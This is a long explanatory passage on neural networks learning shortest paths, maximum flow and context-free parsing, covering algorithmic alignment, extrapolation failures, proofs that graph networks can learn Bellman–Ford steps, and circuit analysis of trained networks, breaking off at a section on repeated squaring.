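# Neural networks trained on shortest paths, maximum flow and context-free parsing: what they learn and why they fail

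## The three problems and what it means for a network to learn them

Three standard problems in computer science are finding the shortest route through a road map, pushing as much as possible through a system of pipes, and working out the grammatical structure of a string of symbols. Textbooks give a fast, exact algorithm for each, which a programmer can write in about a page of code. That code is correct on every valid input, however large.

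Most neural networks trained on these problems go wrong on inputs larger than their training examples, even when they fit those examples almost perfectly. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. The best kind scored above 90% on nearly every algorithm when tested on new inputs of the training size, 16 items, but averaged 45% on inputs of 64 items. Researchers explain failures like this in four main ways: the network's structure does not match the algorithm's, it has too few layers for the steps required, it learns shortcuts that give right answers on the training data without solving the problem, or it produces its answer one symbol at a time and cannot recover from an early mistake.

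Training a network on a problem that a short program already solves is useful mostly as a diagnostic. Researchers can generate as many inputs as they like, of any size and shape, and know the right answer to every one, which is rarely true of the tasks people want networks for. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay by one of the field's early researchers, quotes a peer reviewer who was "just not sure that this research should even exist", and concedes that no network will execute an algorithm better than the algorithm itself.

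### Shortest paths and the Bellman–Ford algorithm

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In a directed graph each edge runs one way, and in a weighted graph each edge has a number called its weight. For example, a weighted directed graph could have four nodes, s, a, b and t, and five edges: s→a with weight 1, s→b with 4, a→b with 2, b→t with 1, and a→t with 5.

Read the weights as lengths. The single-source shortest-path problem asks for the shortest path from one node, here s, to each of the others. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, keeps one number d(v) for every node v, an estimate of its distance from the source. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity. Each round then applies the same update to all nodes at once:

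d(v) ← the smaller of d(v) and the least value of d(u) + w(u→v) over all edges u→v

Here w(u→v) is the length of the edge. On the small graph the estimates develop like this:

| | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Round 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| Round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

After two rounds, t has the value 5, the length of the path s-b-t. This is the shortest path with at most two edges, but not the shortest path overall. In the second round, b also drops from 4 to 3 because the path through a is shorter than the direct edge, but this improvement doesn't reach t until round three. In general, k rounds find the shortest paths with at most k edges. A graph with n nodes and no cycle of negative total length needs at most n − 1 rounds, and each round processes every edge once.

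Many textbook versions update the edges one after another within a round, which can be quicker (if the edges come in the right order, a single pass is enough for this graph). *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) uses the all-at-once form, which matches how a graph network computes. It also has its networks output each node's predecessor on the shortest path. In the example, t's predecessor is b, b's is a, and a's is s, so following the predecessors back from t recovers the whole path.

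### Maximum flow, minimum cut and the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm

In the maximum-flow problem, the same five numbers are capacities, the most that each edge can carry. A flow assigns each edge an amount between zero and its capacity. It must also satisfy conservation, which means that as much flows out of every node except s and t as flows in. The problem is to find a flow that moves the most from s to t. The mathematician T. E. Harris posed it in the 1950s. The textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* recounts that Harris and a retired general, Frank Ross, had been studying the railways between the Soviet Union and its satellite states, represented as a graph of 44 regions and 105 links. They looked for the most traffic the railways could carry and the cheapest way to sever them.

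The minimum-cut problem is to disconnect t from s by removing edges with the least total capacity. A cut divides the nodes into a set S containing s and a set T containing t. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges from S to T, not counting edges from T to S. Any flow from s to t must cross from S to T, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the value of the largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

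The small graph has four cuts, since a and b can each go on either side. With s alone in S, the capacity is 1 + 4 = 5. With s and a in S, it is 4 + 2 + 5 = 11, and with s, a and b, it is 5 + 1 = 6. With s and b in S, the edges from S to T are s→a and b→t, with total capacity 2. The edge a→b doesn't count because it goes from T to S. The smallest cut capacity is 2, so the maximum flow is also 2.

Ford and Fulkerson (1957), in *A Simple Algorithm for Finding Maximal Network Flows*, showed how to find a maximum flow. Their algorithm tracks each edge's residual capacity, which is how much the flow along it can change. In the forward direction this is the unused capacity, and in the backward direction it is the flow already on the edge, which the algorithm can later remove. The algorithm repeatedly searches for an augmenting path, a path from s to t on which every step has some residual capacity,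 and sends as much flow along it as the smallest residual capacity on it allows. It stops when no such path remains.

Suppose the first path the algorithm finds is s-a-b-t. It can send one unit along this path, which fills both s→a and b→t. No path made only of forward edges is left, but the flow is 1, half the maximum. The algorithm can then send a unit along s-b-a-t, whose middle step runs backwards along a→b and cancels the unit there. Node b now receives its unit directly from s, and a sends its unit directly to t, so the flow is 2 and a→b is empty.

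At this point a search from s reaches only b, and {s, b} is the S side of the smallest of the four cuts. Whenever the algorithm stops, the nodes the search can reach form the S side of a minimum cut. Every edge leaving that set must be full and every edge entering it must be empty, or the search would have continued, so the flow equals the capacity of the cut. Ford and Fulkerson's procedure therefore produces both a maximum flow and a cut that proves no larger flow exists.

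The choice of paths affects how many rounds the algorithm needs. The textbook chapter describes a four-node graph in which one edge has capacity 1 and the other four have a large capacity X. If the algorithm keeps choosing paths through the small edge, alternating between forwards and backwards, it adds one unit of flow per round and needs 2X rounds. The Edmonds–Karp rule avoids this by always choosing an augmenting path with the fewest edges. On the example graph, that rule sends one unit along s-a-t and one along s-b-t, without using a→b.

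### Context-free parsing and the CYK algorithm

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which allows one symbol to be replaced by a string of symbols wherever it occurs. For example, starting from S, the rules S→AT, S→AB, T→SB, A→a and B→b generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The capitals are intermediate symbols, and the small letters make up the finished strings. Recognising a string means deciding whether the grammar can generate it. Parsing it also means producing a parse tree, which records which rule built each part. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows more than one tree for the same string, which this one does not.

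The Cocke–Younger–Kasami algorithm, CYK for short, works on grammars whose rules turn a symbol into either two intermediate symbols or one letter. Apart from the special case of the empty string, any context-free grammar has an equivalent in this form, though it may be a good deal bigger. CYK fills a chart with one cell for every substring and writes into each cell all the symbols that can generate that substring. It begins with single letters and moves on to longer and longer pieces. For aabb the finished chart is:

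| Length of piece | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 | From position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | B |
| 2 | none | S | none | |
| 3 | none | T | | |
| 4 | S | | | |

The middle piece, ab, splits into A and B, so the rule S→AB puts an S in its cell. The piece abb, from position 2, can split in two places. Splitting after its first letter gives A followed by bb, but the cell for bb is empty. Splitting after its second letter gives S followed by B, so the rule T→SB puts a T in the cell for abb. The whole string can split in three places, and only the first split works, because A followed by T gives S. An S in the last cell means the grammar generates the string. If the algorithm also records which split and which rule filled each cell, the parse tree can be read from those records.

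CYK tries every split because there is no way to tell in advance which will succeed. A string of n letters has (n³ − n)/6 combinations of a piece and a split point, which is 10 for aabb and 10,660 for a string of 40 letters. For each combination, the algorithm goes through the grammar's rules.

### What the three algorithms have in common

All three algorithms keep a table of partial answers and apply one fixed rule to it until nothing changes or the table is full. Bellman–Ford and CYK are especially similar. If each grammar rule has a weight and the goal is to find the parse with the lowest total weight, each CYK cell is a minimum over sums, as each distance is in Bellman–Ford. Both are forms of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining stored solutions to smaller versions of it.

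A Bellman–Ford update adds a single table entry to a fixed edge length, while a CYK update combines two table entries, one for the left part and one for the right, for every split. The number of pairs to combine for a CYK cell also grows with the length of the piece, whereas the update for a node in a shortest-path problem uses only that node's neighbours, however large the graph is.

In maximum flow, unlike the other two problems, the algorithm may have to undo a step that was reasonable when it was made. Distance estimates only decrease, and a symbol entered in a CYK chart stays there, but the flow on a→b in the example went from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Conservation also makes the flows on different edges depend on each other. A wrong predecessor pointer spoils only the paths that run through that node, whereas changing the flow on one edge alone violates conservation at each of its ends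 other than s and t. The result is then no longer a flow, unless the edge joins s directly to t.

### How graph networks and transformers compute

A graph network keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each node of a graph and updates all the vectors in rounds. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, write a round in a general form that comes to this:

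h(v) ← UPDATE( h(v), AGGREGATE{ (h(v), h(u), w(v,u)) for every neighbour u of v } )

Here h(v) is the vector of node v. The aggregation function combines the neighbours' contributions into one vector, often by passing each through a small neural network and then taking the sum, average, maximum or minimum. The update function combines the result with the node's old vector. Training sets the weights inside these two functions. Since every node uses the same functions, the network can run on a graph of any size.

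If the vector at node v holds d(v), each neighbour u contributes d(u) plus the edge length, and the node takes the minimum, then one round of the network is one round of Bellman–Ford. Robinson (2023) points out in lecture slides for Stanford's *CS224W* that both have an outer loop over rounds and an inner loop over nodes. Because these loops are already built into the network, it only has to learn the addition and the minimum.

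Designers still have to decide how many rounds to run. A network with a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, runs the same number of rounds on every input. Veličković and Ying's 2019 networks instead apply one layer repeatedly. After each round, an extra output estimates whether the computation has finished, and the network runs at most as many rounds as the graph has nodes.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of symbols and keeps a vector for each position. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each position's vector with those of the positions it has access to, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average vectors computed from those positions. A small neural network then processes each position separately. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a string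 of 400 symbols passes through the same number of layers as a string of four.

Attention lets information cross the whole input in one layer, whereas a graph network moves it one edge per round. But a transformer usually receives a graph as text, such as a list of edges, and must work out from the symbols which nodes are joined. Attention also computes a weighted average, which behaves like a minimum only when nearly all the weight falls on one position. The 2022 benchmark by Veličković and colleagues includes a design between the two that connects every node to every other and aggregates by attention.

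### Training on answers and training on steps

In the simplest form of training, the network receives inputs paired with correct outputs, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Nothing in this procedure specifies an algorithm for the network to follow. As Veličković and colleagues note in the benchmark paper, a small set of pairs may not determine which algorithm produced them. For example, every correct sorting method returns the same sorted list, and on small inputs many incorrect methods do too.

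The usual remedy is to train the network on hints, which are intermediate states of the algorithm that it must predict in addition to the final answer. For Bellman–Ford, the hints are essentially the rows of the first table above, together with the predecessors at each round. During training on the benchmark, the network receives the true hint at each step half of the time and its own prediction otherwise, while during testing it receives only its own predictions. The hints skip any loop that a network could carry out in one parallel step, so they do not follow the textbook code line by line. They also leak information at test time, because the benchmark uses the number of hints to set how many rounds the network runs.

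It is unclear whether hints, the intermediate targets used in training, help. In the 2019 experiments, Veličković and colleagues trained networks on 20-node graphs and scored the share of nodes with the right final predecessor. Their best network, trained with hints, scored 96.8% on new 20-node graphs and 88.8% on 100-node graphs, compared with 95.6% and 78.8% without hints. But the best network was also learning a second algorithm, breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from the source. A version trained with the shortest-path steps but no second algorithm scored 81.1% on the large graphs and only 78.3% on the small ones, so most of the ten-point gain on large graphs came from adding the second algorithm. The test set was also small, with 35 graphs of each size. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reports that hints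 did not improve the final output for most algorithms on the CLRS benchmark.

A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. A graph network that aggregates by minimum can express Bellman–Ford, but this does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

Wittig and colleagues prove that for some algorithms, including shortest paths, training on a finite set of small graphs can guarantee a small error on graphs of every size. The training set must contain a graph close to each possible input, under a suitable measure of distance between graphs. The correct answer must not change much between nearby inputs, and a penalty during training must keep the network's output from changing much either. A network that is accurate on the training graphs then cannot be far wrong on any other graph. These conditions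 are demanding, and ordinary training on randomly drawn graphs is not guaranteed to meet them. They also prove that standard graph networks cannot learn certain other tasks at all.

### Tests outside the training distribution

A test is in distribution when its inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution when they come from a different one. The most common difference is input size. The 2019 experiments went from 20 nodes in training to 100 in testing, and the CLRS benchmark goes from 16 to 64. *MINAR* (2026), a study of the circuits inside trained networks, trains on a handful of graphs with at most 6 nodes and tests on hundreds of random graphs with up to 200.

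Graph size does not by itself determine difficulty, though. The *MINAR* network has two layers, which correspond to two rounds of Bellman–Ford, and the number of rounds stays at two while the graphs grow more than thirtyfold. On the four-node example, an exact two-round computation still gives t the value 5. Path length sets how many rounds the algorithm needs, and it can be varied separately from graph size because it may or may not grow with the graph.

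The family of graph largely determines whether shortest paths get longer as graphs grow. Veličković and colleagues drew their 2019 graphs from seven families, including ladders, grids, trees and random graphs. The diameter of a graph is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between any two nodes. A ladder of 20 nodes has a diameter of 10, and a ladder of 100 nodes has a diameter of 50. In their random graphs, the average number of neighbours rises with size, so the same growth barely lengthens the paths. A network that does well on large random graphs may therefore never have processed a long path.

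Researchers can also change the range of the weights, and changing the size of the graph can unintentionally have a similar effect. The 2019 weights all lie between 0.2 and 1, so no distance in a 20-node ladder can exceed 10, while opposite corners of a 100-node ladder are at least 10 apart. A network trained on the smaller ladders therefore has to handle distances it never encountered in training, even though the edge weights stay in the same range. For parsing, the corresponding variables are string length and nesting depth.

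Most published tests change only some of this. The 2019 paper and the CLRS benchmark both test on larger graphs than in training, but keep the same kinds of graph and the same range of weights. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), which rewrites the algorithms' steps as text, acknowledges that a fully out-of-distribution test is hard to construct for a large language model trained on much of the internet.

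A score of 88.8% per node on a graph of 100 nodes means about eleven wrong predecessors in an average graph, and a single one can ruin a route. The CLRS benchmark leaves out problems with numerical answers, including maximum flow, because a score would depend on how each network represents numbers. Veličković and colleagues note that minimum cut would avoid this difficulty, since its answer is a yes or no for each node.

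All of these tests require the correct answer for large inputs, which can be computed for shortest paths, maximum flow and parsing. No fast exact algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On large instances of these problems, the correct answer may be unavailable, and so may the intermediate steps that would serve as hints. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers therefore usually test whether a network finds better tours than other approximate methods do in the same time, rather than whether its answer is correct.

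## First view: the network must be built like the algorithm

A graph network has both of Bellman–Ford's loops built in, so it only has to learn the step inside them. One explanation of the failures, which generalises from this case, is that a network learns an algorithm reliably when its parts match the algorithm's steps, because each part then has only a simple function to learn. When the parts don't match, the network has to learn the loops and comparisons in its weights, and it tends to work only on inputs similar to its training data.

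### Algorithmic alignment

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term algorithmic alignment for this match. Plain multi-layer networks, which take the whole input as one list of numbers, often fail on new inputs where more structured networks succeed. The researchers ruled out expressibility as the cause, because a plain network can compute anything that a graph network can on inputs up to a fixed size. In one task, the network had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of a set of treasures. A plain network that fitted its training data perfectly scored 9% on new sets. When the researchers first sorted the treasures by value, the same kind of network scored perfectly, because it only had to learn a subtraction.

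Their definition turns this into a number. Suppose a network contains n modules, small networks whose weights training sets, and that the whole network would compute the target function g if each module i computed some function f_i. Let C(f_i, ε, δ) be the smallest number of training examples from which a module learns f_i to within an error of ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The network aligns with g at level M if

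n · (the largest C(f_i, ε, δ) over all modules) ≤ M

A small M means good alignment, because even the hardest module then needs few examples. Bellman–Ford's update, d(v) = min over u of d(u) + w(u,v), divides this way. The module that processes one neighbour only has to learn d(u) + w(u,v), the aggregation combines the neighbours' results, and the network repeats these steps over nodes and rounds, which replaces the algorithm's loops. A plain network has no such repetition, so one module has to learn the entire computation, and its C is far larger.

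Xu and colleagues then prove that, under three assumptions, a network that aligns with g at level M can learn g from M examples:

g is (M, O(ε), O(δ))-learnable

Here O(ε) and O(δ) mean that the error and the share of bad inputs are at most constant multiples of ε and δ. When the task is to sum the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the bound on the number of examples is larger for a plain network than for a graph network by a factor that grows as ℓ².

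Two of the assumptions require that small changes in a module's inputs or training data have only small effects. The third is further from practice, because it has the modules learn one after another, each from the correct outputs for its own step, while researchers normally train all the modules together from the final answers. The theorem also assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs and have bounded size. It therefore gives a reason to expect an aligned network to need fewer examples, but no reason to expect it to stay correct on larger graphs.

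For shortest paths, Xu and colleagues used a game whose answer is the minimum cost of reaching a monster. The networks had to learn the cost of each step as well as the route. Every model fitted its training set perfectly, so the test scores measured only generalisation. Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds on these inputs. Graph networks with seven rounds scored 95% and those with four scored 94%, but networks with fewer than four did not generalise well.

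The success with four rounds shows how hard the theory is to test. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a faster version of Bellman–Ford that the network also aligns with. They may well be right, but the theory only requires that some well-aligned algorithm exist, and nobody has a general method for finding the best alignment. So a researcher can explain almost any surprising success by naming an algorithm that nobody had considered beforehand.

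### Why the minimum has to be built in

Several of the same researchers studied larger inputs in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). Most modules contain units called ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines joined at a kink. The graph of a ReLU network is also made of straight pieces, so any line leading away from the training data has a last kink, beyond which the output changes at a constant rate. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, trained ReLU networks approach this straight-line behaviour as the inputs move out of the training range.

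For example, a module trained on y = x² for x between −2 and 2 may fit that range closely. If it continues in a straight line beyond x = 2 with the curve's slope there, 4, it outputs 36 at x = 10 instead of 100. A module trained on a straight line doesn't have this problem if it has learned the right slope.

Bellman–Ford's update combines addition, which is linear, with a minimum, which is nonlinear. A ReLU network can compute the minimum of two numbers exactly, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), but ordinary training doesn't favor the weights that do this. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* therefore recommends building the minimum into the architecture as the aggregation function, so that the modules only need to learn linear functions. In its shortest-path tests, networks trained on graphs of 20–40 nodes extrapolated well to graphs of 50–70 nodes when they aggregated by minimum, but not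 when they aggregated by sum.

A small example shows how a sum goes wrong. Suppose that in training every node has three neighbours, which send it distances of 2, 3 and 4. The minimum is 2 and the sum is 9, so a network that adds can still give the right answer by multiplying by 2/9. If the node instead has 18 neighbours, six sending each distance, the minimum is still 2 but the sum is 54, so the network outputs 12. If every node is like this, the next round adds up 18 estimates that are already six times too large, and its answers are about 36 times too large, ignoring the edge lengths.

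The networks in Xu and colleagues' earlier game also aggregated by sum, and they did well. A sum combined with curved functions can approximate a minimum, because −log(e^(−a) + e^(−b) + …) is close to the smallest of a, b and the rest when the numbers are well separated. Modules can fit those curves over the range of the training data, but outside it they continue as straight lines. Good scores on new inputs of the same size therefore don't show that the network will work on larger ones.

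### The 2019 experiments

Veličković and colleagues had already compared aggregation functions in their 2019 experiments. The modules in their main networks were linear, and in most of the comparison they changed only the aggregation function. They used a maximum where Bellman–Ford uses a minimum, which is equivalent in principle because negating the numbers turns their minimum into a maximum. They trained all the networks on 20-node graphs. The table gives the share of correct final predecessors and the mean squared error of the distances.

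| Aggregation | Predecessors, 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | Distance error, 20 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% | 0.005 | 0.238 |
| Average | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.021 | 91.6 |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% | 0.156 | infinite |
| Attention (best version) | 60.4% | 49.7% | 44.9% | 43.5 | 184 |

On 20 nodes, averaging is less than four points behind taking the maximum, but on 100 nodes it is 45 points behind. An average doesn't grow with the number of neighbours as a sum does, but for random values, the gap between the average and the smallest value usually does. A correction for that gap learned on small neighbourhoods therefore fails on large ones. Neighbourhoods did grow in these tests; in the graphs made of four dense clusters, a node has about 3 neighbours at 20 nodes and about 18 at 100.

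Even the network that used a maximum did not learn Bellman–Ford exactly. When trained on 20-node graphs, its accuracy fell to 76.5% on 500 nodes and 67.7% on 1,500. Training on 100-node graphs instead raised accuracy on 1,000 nodes from 72.7% to 96.3%, recovering most of the loss.

The network also scored much lower on some kinds of graph it had not trained on. After training only on random graphs, it scored 93.9% on random graphs of 100 nodes but 63.3% on trees. After training only on trees, it scored 97.3% on trees and 64.0% on the clustered graphs. An exact Bellman–Ford step works on every graph, so these networks must have learned approximations suited to the graphs they trained on.

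Veličković and colleagues also tried Prim's algorithm, which fits a graph network less well. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. The algorithm adds one node at a time, and each choice requires a comparison across the whole graph, whereas a graph network's aggregation compares only neighbours. As alignment predicts, the network with maximum aggregation chose the right next node 87.9% of the time on 20-node graphs but only 41.4% of the time on 100-node graphs. It still assigned 90.0% of the nodes on the larger graphs their correct predecessor in the tree, a decision that depends only on neighbouring edges.

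### A proof for Bellman–Ford

The strongest evidence for the alignment view is a theorem that covers graphs of every size. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a graph network with minimum aggregation must carry out Bellman–Ford steps if its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is close enough to the lowest possible value on a small, specially chosen training set.

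They begin with a network of one layer and five parameters. Leaving out its ReLUs, it computes

h(v) = w₂ · min over u of ( p·d(u) + q·w(u,v) + b₁ ) + b₂

This is a Bellman–Ford step whenever w₂p = 1, w₂q = 1 and w₂b₁ + b₂ = 0. Eight small graphs are enough to enforce these conditions. Four have a source and one edge of length a, so the correct answer is a, and they test how the network uses edge lengths. The other four are two-edge paths on which the middle node already has distance a and the second edge has length 0. The correct answer at the far node is also a, but here the network must get it from a stored distance. Each type uses four values of a because the ReLUs can switch the computation on or off in four ways. Only the setting with everything on gives accurate answers on all eight graphs. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the network's output on any graph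 differs from the correct value x by at most εx + ε.

The main theorem allows deeper networks with wide modules, which have far more parameters than eight graphs can pin down. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty of η for every nonzero parameter:

loss = average absolute error on the training graphs + η · (number of nonzero parameters)

The proof works by counting nonzero parameters. Let the network have L layers, with modules that are each m layers deep, and let K be the number of Bellman–Ford rounds it should perform. A network can perform the K rounds perfectly with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters, and the training graphs rule out any smaller number. A graph with a single edge of length 1 requires an unbroken chain of nonzero weights through all the update modules, which takes mL parameters. Another small graph requires K of the layers to use both a neighbour's distance and the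 length of the connecting edge, which takes mK + K more.

The lowest possible loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K). A network within ε of it, where ε is smaller than η, cannot have even one parameter to spare. With so few parameters, each node's vector reduces to a single number, and the whole computation reduces to K rounds of the form

h(v) ← μ · min over u of ( h(u) + ν · w(u,v) )

Only the two numbers μ and ν remain free in each round. The rest of the training set consists of paths of K + 1 edges in which all but two of the lengths are zero. One of those two lengths ranges from 0 to 2K, and the other is 0 or 2K + 1. A network that scales distances or edge lengths wrongly gets some of these totals wrong, so a network with a low loss must closely reproduce Bellman–Ford's intermediate values. The penalty η must also be small, because otherwise dropping a parameter could lower the loss even if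 it made some answers wrong.

If the training set has M reachable nodes and the loss is within ε of its minimum, the network's output for every K-round distance x lies between (1 − Mε)x and (1 + Mε)x. For example, with 100 reachable nodes and a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum, each distance is correct to within 1%. The graph can have any size or shape, but its edge lengths must be non-negative and add up to less than the large number that represents infinity.

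In the 2025 abstract, Nerem and colleagues describe a network that exactly implements Bellman–Ford. In the version published in 2026, they claim only that it implements K steps of the algorithm, with an error of O(ε) for a network within ε of the minimum. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover paths with more than K edges, however accurate the network is. To handle longer paths, a user has to run the trained network repeatedly on its own output.

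Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of nonzero parameters directly, because that number changes in jumps. Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which also tends to push unneeded parameters to zero. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman–Ford, using the theorem's graphs and eight extra paths that made training easier. The test set had 200 graphs, including cycles of three and four nodes, dense random graphs and complete graphs of up to 200 nodes. The test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

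They then measured the average relative error on sparse random graphs whose nodes have five neighbours on average. The single pass computes two rounds, and three passes in a row compute six.

| Nodes | Penalty, one pass | Penalty, three passes | No penalty, one pass | No penalty, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 |
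| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

The network without the penalty has the same architecture, and its error in a single pass stays within about 2% on these graphs at every size. But its errors build up when its output is fed back in as input, and on the first test set, which has dense graphs and short cycles, it did badly even in one pass. Building the minimum into the architecture was therefore not enough by itself. The penalty brought the network much closer to an exact step, which can be repeated without errors building up.

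These tests stop at six rounds, so they involve only short paths. The 100-node ladder described earlier has a diameter of 50 and could need 25 passes or more.

### Which other algorithms such networks can learn

Wittig and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind this proof, extended the approach in 2026. Their general theorem requires every possible input to be close to some training graph, but it doesn't usually show how to build such a training set. For shortest paths, they give an explicit training set of K + 1 paths. Their penalty is a weighted sum of the parameters' absolute values, so gradient descent can work directly on the theorem's loss instead of a substitute. A network whose loss is within ε of the minimum computes every K-round distance x with an error of at most ε(x + 1).

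The theory requires a narrower model with exactly K layers, and a penalty and training edge lengths that grow exponentially with K. Wittig and colleagues concede that this growth may be prohibitive in some settings, and that the theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss. Gradient descent did well in their experiments, where networks trained on two or three rounds had a test error of about 0.003 on graphs of both 64 and 1,024 nodes. On the larger graphs, an ordinary absolute-size penalty gave 0.006, and a penalty on squared sizes gave 0.037 on average, with large differences between the three runs.

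The general theorem covers several other algorithms, including PageRank, which ranks web pages by having each node repeatedly average its neighbours' scores. The error from stopping early shrinks by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.85, thirty rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size, so a network with a fixed number of layers can approximate the full answer. For shortest paths, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every graph.

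The guarantee also covers dynamic programs that amount to a shortest-path search. One example is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Each round considers one more item, so the guarantee holds only for a bounded number of items, though for any weight limit.

A standard graph network cannot compute distances from a source unless the input marks the source, because nodes with identical surroundings always receive identical vectors. In the experiments, networks without the mark had errors between 0.82 and 0.99 on 1,024-node graphs. Marking a node doesn't help a network compute the cost of a minimum spanning tree. Wittig and colleagues prove that this task requires a more expressive kind of network.

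Their guarantee also doesn't cover aggregation by plain sum. A network that sums can count a node's neighbours, and this count has no upper limit in a family of ever larger graphs. Any distance measure that suits the theorem must place graphs with very different counts far apart, so no finite training set comes close to every graph in the family. This doesn't prove that training with a sum must fail, but it fits the earlier experiments.

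### Looking inside a trained network

A low test error doesn't reveal what a network computes. *MINAR* examines the computation directly in a trained network of Nerem and colleagues' design. The method runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy, in which all edge lengths are zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes are swapped. It estimates how much each connection between two units contributes to the difference between the two outputs, then assembles the most important connections into a circuit from input to output.

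The circuit contains ten of the network's 18,240 connections. The parameter count in the proof is also ten for two layers, two rounds and two-layer modules (2·2 + 2·2 + 2 = 10). The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the error above 21,000. It is therefore fair to say that training found Bellman–Ford for this network.

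The full network generalised to large test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten-connection circuit did not work on its own until about 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit that also generalised, and the penalty gradually trimmed it.

The *MINAR* researchers also trained a network on shortest paths and breadth-first search together, the combination that had helped in the 2019 experiments. The network was supposed to compute separately whether each node can be reached from the source, and it scored 100% on this task on the large test graphs. Its circuit, however, contained almost nothing beyond Bellman–Ford. To decide whether a node is reachable, the network computes

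2.6463 − 0.2927 · (its internal value for the distance)

and answers yes if the result is positive. This works because unreachable nodes keep the huge starting value that stands for infinity. It also means that a reachable node with a large enough distance would count as unreachable, since the sign changes when the internal value passes about 9. None of the test graphs exposed this shortcut. Building the network like the algorithm had left training free to answer the second question in a way nobody intended, and a perfect score out of distribution hid it.

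Circuits this small may be found only in small networks trained on one or two tasks. The same researchers also trained a network on seven algorithms, and its test accuracy was 82.6% for Bellman–Ford and 36.4% for depth-first search, which explores one branch of a graph at a time. The circuits for the three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped heavily, which may help explain why training on related algorithms together can improve results.

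### How much is left to learn

The main objection to this view is that the designer has already put the answer into the architecture. In the networks that provably learn Bellman–Ford, the designer chose the rounds, the minimum, the starting values and a training set built for the purpose. The network had to learn little more than to add distances and edge lengths without rescaling them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* acknowledges that choosing the right non-linear operation requires knowledge of the task.

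One of Xu and colleagues' own examples illustrates the objection. The subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to zero. They built a network that lists every subset and passes each one to a learned module. Their design supplied the exhaustive search, so the module only had to learn to check whether each subset sums to zero. For 30 numbers, the list has more than a billion entries. This network scored 98%, while the other networks scored below 80%.

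Defenders of the approach mostly accept the description but dispute its importance. Wittig and colleagues present the classical algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks can learn, and say they don't mean to replace existing solvers. Nerem and colleagues argue that a reliable learned step is useful as a component of a larger network that does more than find shortest paths. The monster game gives some support to this argument, because the network had to learn the unknown step costs from examples, and a textbook solver needs those costs before it can start.

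The reply convincingly explains why the networks fail. With the right aggregation, penalty and training graphs, gradient descent found a step that works on graphs many times larger than those in training, so the failures are not inherent in learning from examples. The reply is less useful to someone who wants a network to find an unknown algorithm, because alignment then gives no direct guidance on what to build. For that case, Xu and colleagues suggest an automated search over possible network structures.

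## Second view: the network has too few layers for the steps required

Nerem and colleagues' guarantee covers only a fixed number of Bellman–Ford rounds. This limit suggests another explanation for the failures. A network may learn the right kind of step but have too few layers for all the steps a large input requires.

This limit is easy to prove for graph networks. Information crosses one edge per layer, so a two-layer network cannot measure a path of 64 edges. The limit is harder to establish for transformers, because attention can connect any two positions in one layer, and some algorithms that use such connections need far fewer rounds than Bellman–Ford.

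### Repeated squaring

On a path of 64 edges, Bellman–Ford takes 64 rounds. Repeated squaring takes fewer because it joins whole paths together. Let D_k(i,j) be the length of the shortest path from i to j with at most k edges, with D_k(i,i) = 0. Any path of up to 2k edges has a midpoint m that splits it into two paths of up to k edges each, so

D_2k(i,j) = min over m of ( D_k(i,m) + D_k(m,j) )

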